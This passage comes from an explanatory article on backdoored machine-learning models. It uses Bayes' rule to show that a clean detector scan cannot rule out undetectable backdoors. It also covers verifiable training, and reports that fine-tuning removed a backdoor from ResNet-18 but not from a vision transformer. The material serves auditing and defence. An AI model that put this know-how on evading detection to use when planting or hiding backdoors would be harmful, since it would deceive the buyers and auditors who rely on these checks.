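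None of these papers proves that a poisoned backdoor must be visible in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning probably can't produce undetectable backdoors, but they base this on the success of existing defences. Some networks trained on poisoned data have passed through CLP almost unchanged.

### What a clean scan is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean scan should reassure a buyer. Let $t$ be the share of backdoored models that a detector flags and $f$ the share of clean models it flags. If the detector doesn't flag a model, then

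$$\text{odds of a backdoor after the scan} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - t}{1 - f} .$$

With $t = 0.99$ and $f = 0.02$, a scan that finds nothing divides the odds of a backdoor by about 98. For a perfectly undetectable backdoor, $t$ equals $f$, so the scan leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose 1% of models have a backdoor, and the detector flags 99% of these. A clean scan lowers the risk of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.01%. Now suppose half of the backdoors come from suppliers who have hidden them from every efficient test. A clean scan then lowers the risk only to about 0.51%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from those suppliers, and more weight tests can't reduce their share.

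A clean result is therefore evidence against the kinds of attack on which someone has measured $t$, but it can't prove that a model has no backdoor. Scanning can still be useful, because none of the theorems shows how to hide a backdoor planted through poisoned data alone.

The theorems limit only what an auditor can learn by testing a finished model. A client who pays for training could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the supplier followed the agreed algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this would block their white-box backdoor, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach also doesn't help a buyer who downloads a finished model or relies on the supplier to design the training.

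A buyer can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the fully connected layers of their backdoored networks on a few hundred clean pictures. This cut the attack success rate from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on SVHN, but the rate stayed above 99% for the vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy recovered quickly even in networks whose backdoors remained.
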